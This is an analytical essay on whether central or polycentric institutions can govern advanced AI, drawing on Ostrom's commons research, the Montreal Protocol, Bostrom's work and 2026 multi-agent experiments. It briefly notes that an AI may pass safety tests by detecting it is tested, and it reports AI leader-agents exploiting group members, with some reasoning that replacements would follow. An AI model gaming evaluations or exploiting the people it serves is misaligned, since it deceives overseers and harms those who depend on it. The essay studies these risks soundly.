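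The historian Adam Tooze thinks the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project is too comforting. In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI race is not a modern Manhattan Project"), he objects to Trump's White House linking its AI programme, the Genesis Mission, to the wartime project. The atomic bomb came from a government programme, while AI grew out of private companies and the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) draw a different lesson from nuclear history, that countries should work on governing AI at home before they aim for international frameworks.

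A supporter could accept these criticisms and still use the project as a model for speed and security. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* makes a similar case, describing how the army guarded each site and worked with the FBI to watch for spies. It also argues that the AI race relies on known mathematics and model designs, and that much of the contest is therefore about infrastructure, such as access to chips.

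The argument about infrastructure is fairly convincing, but the one about security is weaker, because at least four spies got past the army's defences. Theft could also do more damage now. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories after it stole the bomb's design, whereas a country that stole a model's weights could run the model on chips it already owned.

Building more capable AI meets most of the conditions that the successful projects shared. Developers have methods that work, and many tests give results within days. But competing companies are already building more capable AI very quickly. The US government's first payment for atomic research, in February 1940, was $6,000, so a central project could speed up the work a lot. An AI project today would take over an industry that already has huge data centres and thousands of researchers.

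Making advanced AI safe meets the conditions less well. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and his colleagues calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Nobody has a theory that could give similar reassurance about a superintelligence, and an AI may pass a safety test only because it detected that it was being tested. A central project could still make progress on the measurable parts, such as whether thieves can steal the model's weights. If it followed the Manhattan Project's example on the rest, it would fund several teams to try different approaches to alignment and leave room for outsiders like Abelson.

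Deciding how society should live with advanced AI looks more like the energy programmes. People may want AI to make them richer without taking away work they value, and they will disagree about how to trade one off against the other. No single test could show that a government had got the balance right. Millions of employers, schools and families also have to decide what to use AI for.

Operation Warp Speed ran into a similar limit with a much simpler technology. Paying companies to make vaccines didn't make everyone want them. By May 2023, long after there were enough doses for everyone, about three in ten Americans still hadn't completed the initial course.

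## How polycentric governance has performed

General Groves could redirect the Manhattan Project because one chain of command controlled it. Many public services have no single chain of command. A large American metropolitan area may have dozens of separate police departments and water suppliers, and in the 1950s many reformers called this chaos and wanted to merge them. In 1961 the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, argued that this arrangement might be a sensible way to govern. They called it polycentric, meaning that several centres of authority make their own decisions, often with overlapping duties. The centres can work as a system if they compete, make contracts with one another and have somewhere to take their disputes.

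### Why overlapping authorities might learn

Suppose twenty towns run their own water supplies and one of them tries a new way of charging. The others can copy it if it works. If it fails, only that town suffers, and its residents can see that their neighbours are doing better. A single merged authority would make the same mistake in all twenty towns, leaving none for comparison. When responsibilities overlap, a county or state agency with similar duties can also step in if a town fails. But overlap costs money, and each authority may leave a problem for another to solve.

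Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and also a political scientist, tested the idea on police forces in the 1970s. She and her colleagues never found a large central department that did better than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. However, the best size depended on the service, and metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few organizations ran the radio networks and crime laboratories.

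She went on to study resources that many people share and can use up, such as fisheries, forests and groundwater. Economists often assumed that the users would ruin such a resource unless a government imposed rules or somebody owned it. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and found many groups that had managed well by themselves. She hoped to identify the specific rules that worked, but they differed too much from place to place. The lasting arrangements shared only some broader features, which she called design principles:

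- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who bear more of the costs get more of the benefits.
- Most people affected by the rules can help change them.
- Users, or monitors who answer to them, watch the resource and the people using it.
- Penalties start small and grow if somebody keeps breaking the rules.
- People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
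- The government lets users make their own rules.
- If the resource is part of a larger system, organizations at several levels share the work.

Penalties start small because honest people sometimes break rules. A farmer who takes water out of turn may have misread the schedule, and a token fine shows him that somebody noticed. Ostrom's team found no group that threatened to stop cooperating forever after one violation, though game theorists had often assumed that groups keep people honest this way.

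A later review of over 100 studies found that about two-thirds supported the principles. This is fairly good evidence that the principles are associated with success, but it doesn't show that they cause it. Neighbours who already trust each other may find it easier both to write good rules and to share water.

In one series of experiments, eight people at a time divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less as more people used it. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource. In theory, selfish players would put in 64, and the actual players put in even more. They did much better once they could talk face to face, although nobody could enforce their promises. Groups that talked and chose to set up their own system of fines earned about 90 percent of the maximum.

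Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a similar experiment with villagers in Colombia who depended on local forests. In five villages, people could talk between rounds. In five others, the experimenters imposed the ideal limit on harvesting, with a 1 in 16 chance of an inspection and a fine for exceeding the limit. Villagers under the imposed limit harvested more than those who could talk. Stricter enforcement might have worked better, but governments in poor rural areas often can't afford it.

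### Irrigation in Nepal

The best-known field comparison is between canals that Nepali farmers run themselves and canals run by a government agency. In *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital*, Ostrom compares 183 farmer-run systems with 48 agency-run ones. The farmers generally kept their canals in better repair, lost less water along the way and grew more crops on the same land. The clearest difference was at the tail end, the part of a canal farthest from the river, where enough water arrived predictably in 53 percent of the farmer-run systems and 11 percent of the agency-run ones.

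The agency's canals had better equipment, including steel gates and concrete linings. Lining a canal helped because less water leaked before the tail end. But systems with permanent headworks, the structures that divert water from the river, did worse than those with temporary ones. Ostrom's explanation is that farmers must repeatedly rebuild temporary headworks of mud and wood, and the farmers near the river can't do this alone. They need workers from the tail end, who can demand a fair share of water in return. Once an agency builds headworks that need little repair, the farmers near the river can water their own fields first and ignore everyone else.

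The farmers also know more about their canals. Bastakoti and Shivakoti (2011) found that farmers generally wrote the rules for the systems they ran, based on local conditions and shared beliefs, while outside officials mostly wrote the rules for the agency's systems. This fits Hayek's argument about local knowledge.

Nobody assigned the canals to farmers or the agency at random, so the agency may have ended up with harder cases. Ostrom's team tried to correct for this by adding larger farmer-run systems and smaller agency-run ones to the sample. The farmers still did better after the researchers allowed for size, slope and other physical differences. Regmi's *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal* cites an earlier study by Wai Fung Lam that also found higher yields in farmer-run systems. But some farmer-run systems failed completely. Households headed by women, Dalits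 (people from the lowest castes) and owners of small plots also tend to get less water from Nepal's canals, although they do better where farmers are in charge.

Local control does not always decide how well a forest does. In a study of 163 forests in several countries, the 76 that governments had officially protected were no denser than the other 87. Other studies in the same research programme found that forests did better where the people who used them kept watch, which a government can allow in forests it owns.

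### The Montreal Protocol

Unlike farmers on the same canal, countries that share an atmosphere can't see what the others are doing and don't live under one government. In the 1970s scientists realized that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs. In 1990, with stronger evidence, the members agreed to phase them out completely.

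The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to phase out CFCs and money to help them do it. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) publication *Expanding the Watch*, several bodies carry out the funded projects, including three UN agencies and the World Bank. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Every country eventually did.

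Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out more than 99 percent of the production and use of the chemicals it controls, and WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980s level by about 2050. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990–2010. Weather made the loss greater in 2026, but NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, says the long-term recovery is still on track. Without the treaty, emissions at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s would have destroyed almost the whole layer by mid-century, according to Laura Revell of the University of Canterbury in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025).

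The treaty's members also corrected some mistakes. Many companies had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members agreed to cut these too, through the Kigali Amendment. WMO counts 164 parties to the amendment and expects it to prevent up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again. Measurements from South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. Such monitoring needs continued funding, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

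### Climate agreements

Governments have negotiated about climate change for over thirty years with much less success. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries only. The United States never ratified it, and Canada, on course to miss its target by a wide margin, announced in 2011 that it was leaving. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each one chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has left that agreement twice. Annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 percent higher than in 1990.

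Free riding explains a lot of this. Suppose a country can spend $1 billion on an emissions cut that prevents $3 billion of damage worldwide. If 2 percent of that damage would have happened within its borders, it gains only $60 million. If fifty such countries all made the cut, each would spend $1 billion and gain $3 billion. But each would do better still if it spent nothing and the other forty-nine made the cut.

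Polycentric climate efforts have done some good. Cities and companies that burn less fuel can save money and have cleaner air whatever other countries do, which is one reason Elinor Ostrom didn't want everyone to wait for a global treaty. Germany's subsidies for solar power also helped make panels cheaper for the whole world. These actions have slowed the growth of emissions but haven't yet reversed it.

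### Smallpox

The campaign against smallpox had a clearer centre. In 1967, when the disease was still infecting at least 10 million people a year, the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified effort to eradicate it. A small office in Geneva, led by the American doctor Donald Henderson, set standards for vaccines, collected reports of cases and sent help where it was needed, but it couldn't give orders to any government.

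Much of the original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population in affected countries. A better method came from eastern Nigeria in December 1966, when William Foege's team didn't have enough vaccine for everyone. Missionaries with radios helped the team find each outbreak, and it vaccinated the people nearby. This stopped the disease even where many people remained unvaccinated, and other countries adapted the method. In India, health workers went from house to house with a picture of a child with smallpox, and later offered rewards to anyone who reported a case. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

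WHO had tried to eradicate malaria in much of the world with a more uniform plan that relied heavily on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. The campaign began in 1955, and WHO gave up on eradication as its goal in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT. Henderson thought the campaign had been too rigid. But malaria is also much harder to eradicate than smallpox. Mosquitoes spread it, people can catch it repeatedly, and there was no vaccine, whereas one smallpox vaccination protected a person for years.

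### Why some coalitions succeed

Ozone was an easier problem than climate partly because so few companies made CFCs. One of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply, while almost every business uses fossil fuels. CFCs also had fairly cheap substitutes, which the same companies could sell. The United States, the country with the most influence, had little incentive to free ride, because its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that controlling CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted.

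People could also check whether others were complying, which helped. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, and a smallpox rash is easy to recognize, so a health official couldn't hide an outbreak for long. But detecting violations isn't enough. Canada was visibly missing its Kyoto target, and it withdrew from the protocol. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would have faced trade restrictions.

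By these standards, advanced AI is a mixed case. Like CFCs, it has few leading producers, but a company that gives up training a more powerful model has no cheap substitute to sell. Outsiders can see a large data centre but not what its owner is training there, so coalition strategies for AI would depend heavily on inspectors getting inside.

### A model of leaders who can exploit their members

Farmers near the river share water when they need their neighbours' labour. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, study a similar relationship between a leader and the members of a group. In their model, each of *n* agents can stay independent or join a group and let its leader decide for them. A group has a fixed cost κ in every round, which its *m* members (including the leader) share equally. An independent agent pays all of κ alone. Ordinary members also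 lose ℓ in each round because they have given up control. Joining an honest leader's group is therefore worthwhile if

κ − κ/*m* ≥ ℓ, or *m* ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ)

This favours large groups. But the leader can also exploit a member, taking *d* from that member in every round. Members can't leave for *L* rounds, after which an exploited member notices and leaves with probability α. The leader then has one fewer person to share the cost with, so the leader's own share rises by κ/(*m* − 1) − κ/*m*, which is κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)). If the game continues after each round with probability δ, and nobody replaces the lost member, the leader does better by staying honest when

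αδ^*L* × κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)) ≥ *d*(1 − δ^*L*)

The left side shrinks quickly as the group grows, because a leader with many members loses little when one leaves. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, *d* = 0.4, δ = 0.99, *L* = 5 and α = 1. With these values, joining is worthwhile in a group of three or more. A leader who exploits one member for five rounds gains about 1.96 in total. If that member then leaves for good, the leader loses about 2.26 in a group of seven, but only about 1.70 in a group of eight. The threat of leaving therefore protects members in groups of up to seven, so thirty agents would need at least five leaders.

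They then ran the game with groups of 30 AI agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. In five runs, one randomly chosen agent began as the leader of everyone. In five matching runs, every agent began independent and could volunteer to lead. After that, the rules were the same, and each run lasted 20 periods of five rounds. Exploited members always left at the end of a period, but leaders could recruit replacements, which they couldn't do in the model.

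| | Began with one leader | Began with everyone independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven agents | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| How often leaders exploited their members, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the total gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

All ten runs produced several groups at some point, whichever way they began. Groups repeatedly grew, mistreated people, lost members and formed again, and some reached 14 agents. Starting without a leader seems to have helped members a little. They did slightly better than independent agents in all five of those runs. In four of the five runs that began with one leader, members would have been better off alone, which is how leaders could take more than 100 percent of the gains. But five pairs of runs are too few to be confident about the size of the difference. Leaders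 behaved badly under both conditions, so having several centres didn't make them accountable.

The main reason may be that leaders could replace the members they lost. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same decisions that Luna faced. Sol began exploiting someone new in 41.8 percent of cases, compared with 31.8 percent for Luna. When only Sol chose to exploit, its written explanations often mentioned that new or returning members would fill the gap, while Luna's mostly mentioned the higher costs that would follow. This is a problem for Naam's hope that users will discipline AI companies by switching between models, because a company with plenty of new customers can mistreat some of its old ones and replace those who leave.

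### Teams that did better with some central coordination

Two other studies in 2026 found that groups of AI agents often did worse than one agent working for everybody. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

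When one agent did the whole job, it usually favoured safety. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the program. With the strongest model, Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was only about 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a stronger model doesn't reliably make a safer team, and a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a team will do on another.

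Much of the problem on the sepsis task was that nobody took responsibility for the whole program. Agents in a team were less likely to test it on real records, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, though they explained much less on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having the agents review each other's work, telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety, and requiring them to report concerns to the manager, but none of these worked reliably. The best remedy was a written safety specification together with one programmer who had the authority to change anyone's code.

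This supports central coordination by someone whose job is the safety of the finished product and who can act without asking. The team already had a manager in charge, but sending every concern to that manager didn't solve the problem.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, looked at agents that work for different people and share something scarce. They compared a team in which each person has an agent with a single coordinator that serves everyone, using 77 scenarios of four kinds. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

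| Shared resource | Separate agents that can talk | One coordinator | What helped the separate agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | A team lead told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| Queue for software changes | 81% of the best possible value | 92% | A known order of priority (97% with a team lead who also dropped the last change) |
| Clinic's full calendar | 70.5% of urgent cases handled properly | 84.3% | Clear instructions on booking urgent patients (95.3%) |
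| Group food orders and travel bookings | Honoured one person's special request about half as often as the coordinator | – | A check that stopped agents from placing an order before reading their messages |

Larger teams had more trouble. In the computing task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Messaging didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without it, perhaps because they could still read shared notes about each patient.

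Adding a lead was only sometimes the solution. With the software queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order of priority. At the clinic, separate agents with better instructions did much better than the coordinator. For group orders, letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. These results fit Ostrom's work fairly well, because the agents often lacked a good rule that everyone knew.

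Agents that think alike can also interfere with each other. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could together complete up to eight jobs if they spread out their requests. Groups using Sol completed 6 on average. This rose to 7.25 when each agent's instructions contained a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine were given the same number. The different numbers seem to have helped the agents make different choices without anyone directing them.

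### How far simulated agents resemble governments

These experiments differ from real politics most in how they treat the leader. In *Worse Together*, the coordinator receives everyone's requests and has no interests of its own. Beijing had no such advantage during the Great Leap Forward. *The Delegation Dilemma* gives leaders a reason to exploit people and no courts, elections or journalists to fear. The studies can suggest how much a loyal leader might gain for people and how much a selfish one might take, but they can't show which kind a government or an AI company would be.

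The agents' circumstances were also artificial. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues chose the costs that make seven the largest safe group, and other costs would give a different number. An agent in their game could leave a bad leader after five rounds, while a country usually can't leave a dangerous neighbour. Swapping Luna for Sol changed how often leaders exploited members, so the results may not hold for the next model, let alone for people. The experiments are more useful for finding possible problems that researchers can then look for in real institutions, such as leaders who can easily replace the members they lose. The evidence from Nepal is more informative about people because the farmers had real crops to lose and had lived with their rules for years.

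The experiments are more direct evidence about companies and governments that hand work to teams of AI agents. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a regulator or an AI safety team might soon use many agents to check a new model. If each agent checks a single part and assumes another is responsible for the whole, they could all miss a danger that one agent working alone would have caught. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, but their results are a good reason to test the whole team before relying on it, even if the model behaves well alone.

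## Whether many independent actors can prevent a shared catastrophe

When one of twenty towns tries a bad way of charging for water, the other nineteen can learn from it. That advantage disappears if one town's mistake can kill people in all twenty. Canals and police forces are well suited to experiments because their failures mostly stay local, but a failure of advanced AI might spread.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

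Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and never being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the alternative history, no government could confiscate all the glass, and among billions of people some would use the method for revenge, for extortion or out of curiosity.

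The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
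- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

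The more harm a single attack could do, the more reliable prevention has to be. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working for a year to make a weapon. If the result is one small nuclear bomb, most cities will probably survive even if other groups do the same. If it is a germ that can kill billions after a single release, he expects civilization to last only a few years. Suppose one person in a million would attempt such an attack, which is about 8,000 people worldwide. Police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight. Eight small nuclear bombs would be horrific, but civilization could survive them, whereas it might not survive the release of even one such germ.

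With a germ like that, one country with lax policing would endanger all the others. Bostrom describes an extreme solution in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and an AI watches for suspicious activity. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. He doesn't say people should build it, and he warns that a world government could become a single point of failure. But he also warns against waiting for a clear threat, because such a system would take years to build and there might be only days of notice.

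Small groups aren't the only danger he considers, and a central authority would help with some dangers more than others:

| What goes wrong | Example | What could prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small groups can cause ruin | Easy nuclear bombs | Near-perfect policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by attacking first | Nuclear forces that a surprise attack could wipe out | An authority or agreement strong enough to bind those states |
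| Many people each do a little harm | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Rules that every country enforces |
| Everyone misjudges a new technology | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Better knowledge, since a central authority could make the same mistake |

Expert error is a real problem for centralized strategies. In 1954 the US government tested a new hydrogen bomb. It alone ran the test, and no competitor could set the bomb off early. Its scientists calculated that the bomb would explode with a force of 6 megatons, or 8 at most, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it wouldn't contribute. The force was 15 megatons, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

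Frontier AI is easier to police than glass and batteries because training a leading model takes a large data centre, so inspectors would have to watch dozens of developers rather than billions of people. That may change if Yudkowsky is right that weaker and weaker actors will become able to build dangerous AI. A widely available model could also make other technologies, such as genetic engineering, easier to misuse. One of Bostrom's more modest suggestions is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone own a synthesis machine. This would centralize one dangerous step without restricting the rest of biology.

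### How one mistaken actor can decide for everyone

Well-meaning people can cause disasters too. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin introduced wild rabbits to Australia, as many other people could have done. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when many actors can each act alone, the most mistaken one can decide for them all.

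Suppose *N* actors could each take a harmful step, and each has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten actors can each take a harmful step alone, and each independently errs 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. A single decider would take it only 10 percent of the time. If eleven actors vote instead and the step needs a majority, at least six must err at once. The chance of exactly six errors is 462 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁵, and adding the cases with seven or more brings the total to about 0.03 percent. Involving more actors can therefore make a mistake much more likely or much less likely, depending on whether each can act alone or needs the agreement of a majority.

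These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. AI developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and may rely on the same safety tests. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a flawed test fools everyone at once, and that separate errors make up the rest of each actor's 10 percent:

| Who can take the harmful step | All errors independent | Half of each actor's errors shared | All errors shared |
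| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of ten actors | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| A single decider | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of eleven | 0.03% | 5% | 10% |

Shared beliefs weaken the curse, because ten actors who all think alike are no more dangerous than one. But they reduce the benefit of voting far more. In the middle column, a vote is only twice as safe as a single decider, whereas with independent errors it is more than 300 times as safe. An international board for AI would therefore add a lot of safety if its members ran their own tests, but very little if they all relied on one laboratory's report.

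The model also assumes that every actor is trying to do what is best for everyone. A company that earns money from releasing its AI and fears that a competitor will release first may err more than 10 percent of the time.

### The power to act and the power to decide

Ten companies could share power over dangerous training runs by letting any one of them start a run alone, or by requiring six to agree before any can start. Someone who dislikes central control can consistently reject the first arrangement for irreversible steps.

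Requiring everyone to agree would prevent even more mistakes, but it would also block good ideas. If each of ten actors independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe and useful step, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will veto it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and give the United Nations Security Council veto as an example. A veto makes sense for a training run that might kill everyone, since one wrong approval would do much more harm than many wrong refusals, but it would be a bad way to approve safety research.

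Voters also have to accept the result, which they can sometimes do without a central authority. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed on safety guidelines. But the pause lasted less than a year, and nobody had yet built a large industry on the technique.

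National laws may not be enough for AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if every country makes its own rule, the most optimistic country decides whether the step goes ahead, so the unilateralist's curse returns among governments. Letting only capable actors vote is also a problem, because people who think a technology is too dangerous tend not to develop it. A vote among AI developers would therefore leave out many of those who had doubts.

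An actor who can't communicate with the others could still correct for the curse by asking why nobody else has acted. In one example, the true values of possible projects average zero, and both those values and people's errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead with any project it estimates to be worth more than zero. If either of two actors could go ahead, each should do so only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four actors the threshold rises to 1. This correction doesn't require a government, but a company in a race has good reason to believe that its competitors are hesitating because they are behind.

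*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, defends people who act without waiting for society's consent, and notes that others tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody. Bostrom and colleagues accept that dissenters are responsible for much progress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Such cases are a good reason not to demand conformity about everything. An employee who reveals that a company hid a failed safety test is also acting alone, and may be the only person able to stop a disaster.

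### Losing control without a villain

The dangers discussed so far come from somebody's malice or mistake. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires neither and could happen even if every AI did exactly what its user asked. Nora Ammann, whose hopeful scenario relies on coalitions, is a co-author.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that institutions need people. About 60 percent of US GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Because people earn and spend so much of the money, the economy makes a lot of what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse an order. The researchers think this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments serving their citizens.

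AI could remove that dependence through ordinary competition. A company that lets an AI make important decisions may be faster and cheaper than a competitor that has people check each one. The competitor then has to copy it or lose customers. Countries face similar pressure with their armies and civil services. Companies that replace workers can spend the savings on lobbying for weaker rules. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less need to please its citizens, as is already true of some governments with large oil revenues. People might grow richer for years while losing influence, and only later find that AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy.

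This resembles cases where many people each do a little harm. Suppose a habit would destroy civilization if half the world took it up. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent of annual income could tempt that many people to do so. A company that can replace an expensive department with AI faces a much bigger temptation, and its managers may see no harm in it.

A world authority could reduce some of the pressure on companies and countries to gain an advantage by giving AI more control. It could reserve certain decisions for people and punish any company or country that broke the rule. One country acting alone couldn't do this. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI's influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least power. They therefore think these limits would need international coordination.

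Central control would end competition, but it would not make people necessary again. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Citizens would rely on the government for money, but it would no longer depend on them. A world government would have no foreign competitors to keep up with, but it might still prefer AI officials because they are cheap and obedient. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

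In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in this story each loss of control leads to further losses while hardly anyone organizes against them. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money. They could therefore turn against AI long before it ran the economy, and demands to nationalize AI companies suggest that this has already started.

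Jedlička is probably right that the process is unlikely to be smooth. But resistance may fail, and he expects it could cause serious social conflict. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and stop it, and respond that companies and governments could use their growing power to weaken any opposition. The outcome may depend on whether people object while employers and armies still need them.

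Inspectors could also miss the danger by looking at one AI at a time. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that human-level general ability may first appear in groups of AI agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent has that ability. Requiring permits for large training runs wouldn't catch a danger from thousands of modest models working together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting agents trade in markets that are partly or completely sealed off from the outside world, with audits, reputations and human oversight.

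### Whether defence can stay ahead

Supporters of distributed strategies reply that almost everyone wants to prevent a catastrophe. They argue that if careful companies and governments have most of the world's computing power, their AIs can find weaknesses and develop protection faster than an attacker can exploit those weaknesses. Buterin's defensive acceleration is based on this hope. Bostrom also favours speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protection comes first. But he doesn't think this is enough if attackers have a lasting advantage over defenders.

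Even when defenders have most of the computing power, attackers can still find some flaws first. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, and each side's chance of finding any given flaw first equals its share of the computing power. Defenders with 90 percent would find about 90 flaws first, and attackers about ten. The chance that the defenders find all 100 first is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of finding them all first, they would need about 99.9 percent of the computing power.

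Defenders can improve these odds by searching the program for flaws before they release it and by designing systems in which one flaw gives an attacker very little. So the reply is most convincing where defenders get a head start and can survive a few failures.

They also have to fix what they find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), organizations that bought "tech on the cheap" are exposed to AI that can find and exploit old weaknesses. Even if a leading AI company found every flaw in a water company's computers, it might be unable to make the water company replace those computers.

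Defense looks harder in biology than in software. A software company can patch millions of phones within days, but a new vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Even Operation Warp Speed, which was extremely fast, took about seven months to reach the first vaccinations, while an engineered disease could spread around the world in weeks. Air filters and checks on DNA orders would help, but only if they were already in place. Bostrom thinks effective protection against nuclear weapons may not be possible.

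The reply fails if one actor gets a decisive strategic advantage, as Ammann accepts for her own plan. Defenders also need to trust their own AIs. If most of them used the same misaligned model, their share of the computing power would work against them.

### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

In late 2026 two competing companies had to handle a dangerous discovery that either could have released alone. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a routine software repair can't remove them. They don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

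Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the newer standards but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

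The US government coordinated this one decision, although two competitors had made the discoveries. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster upgrades, and eight technology companies backed the call. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA.

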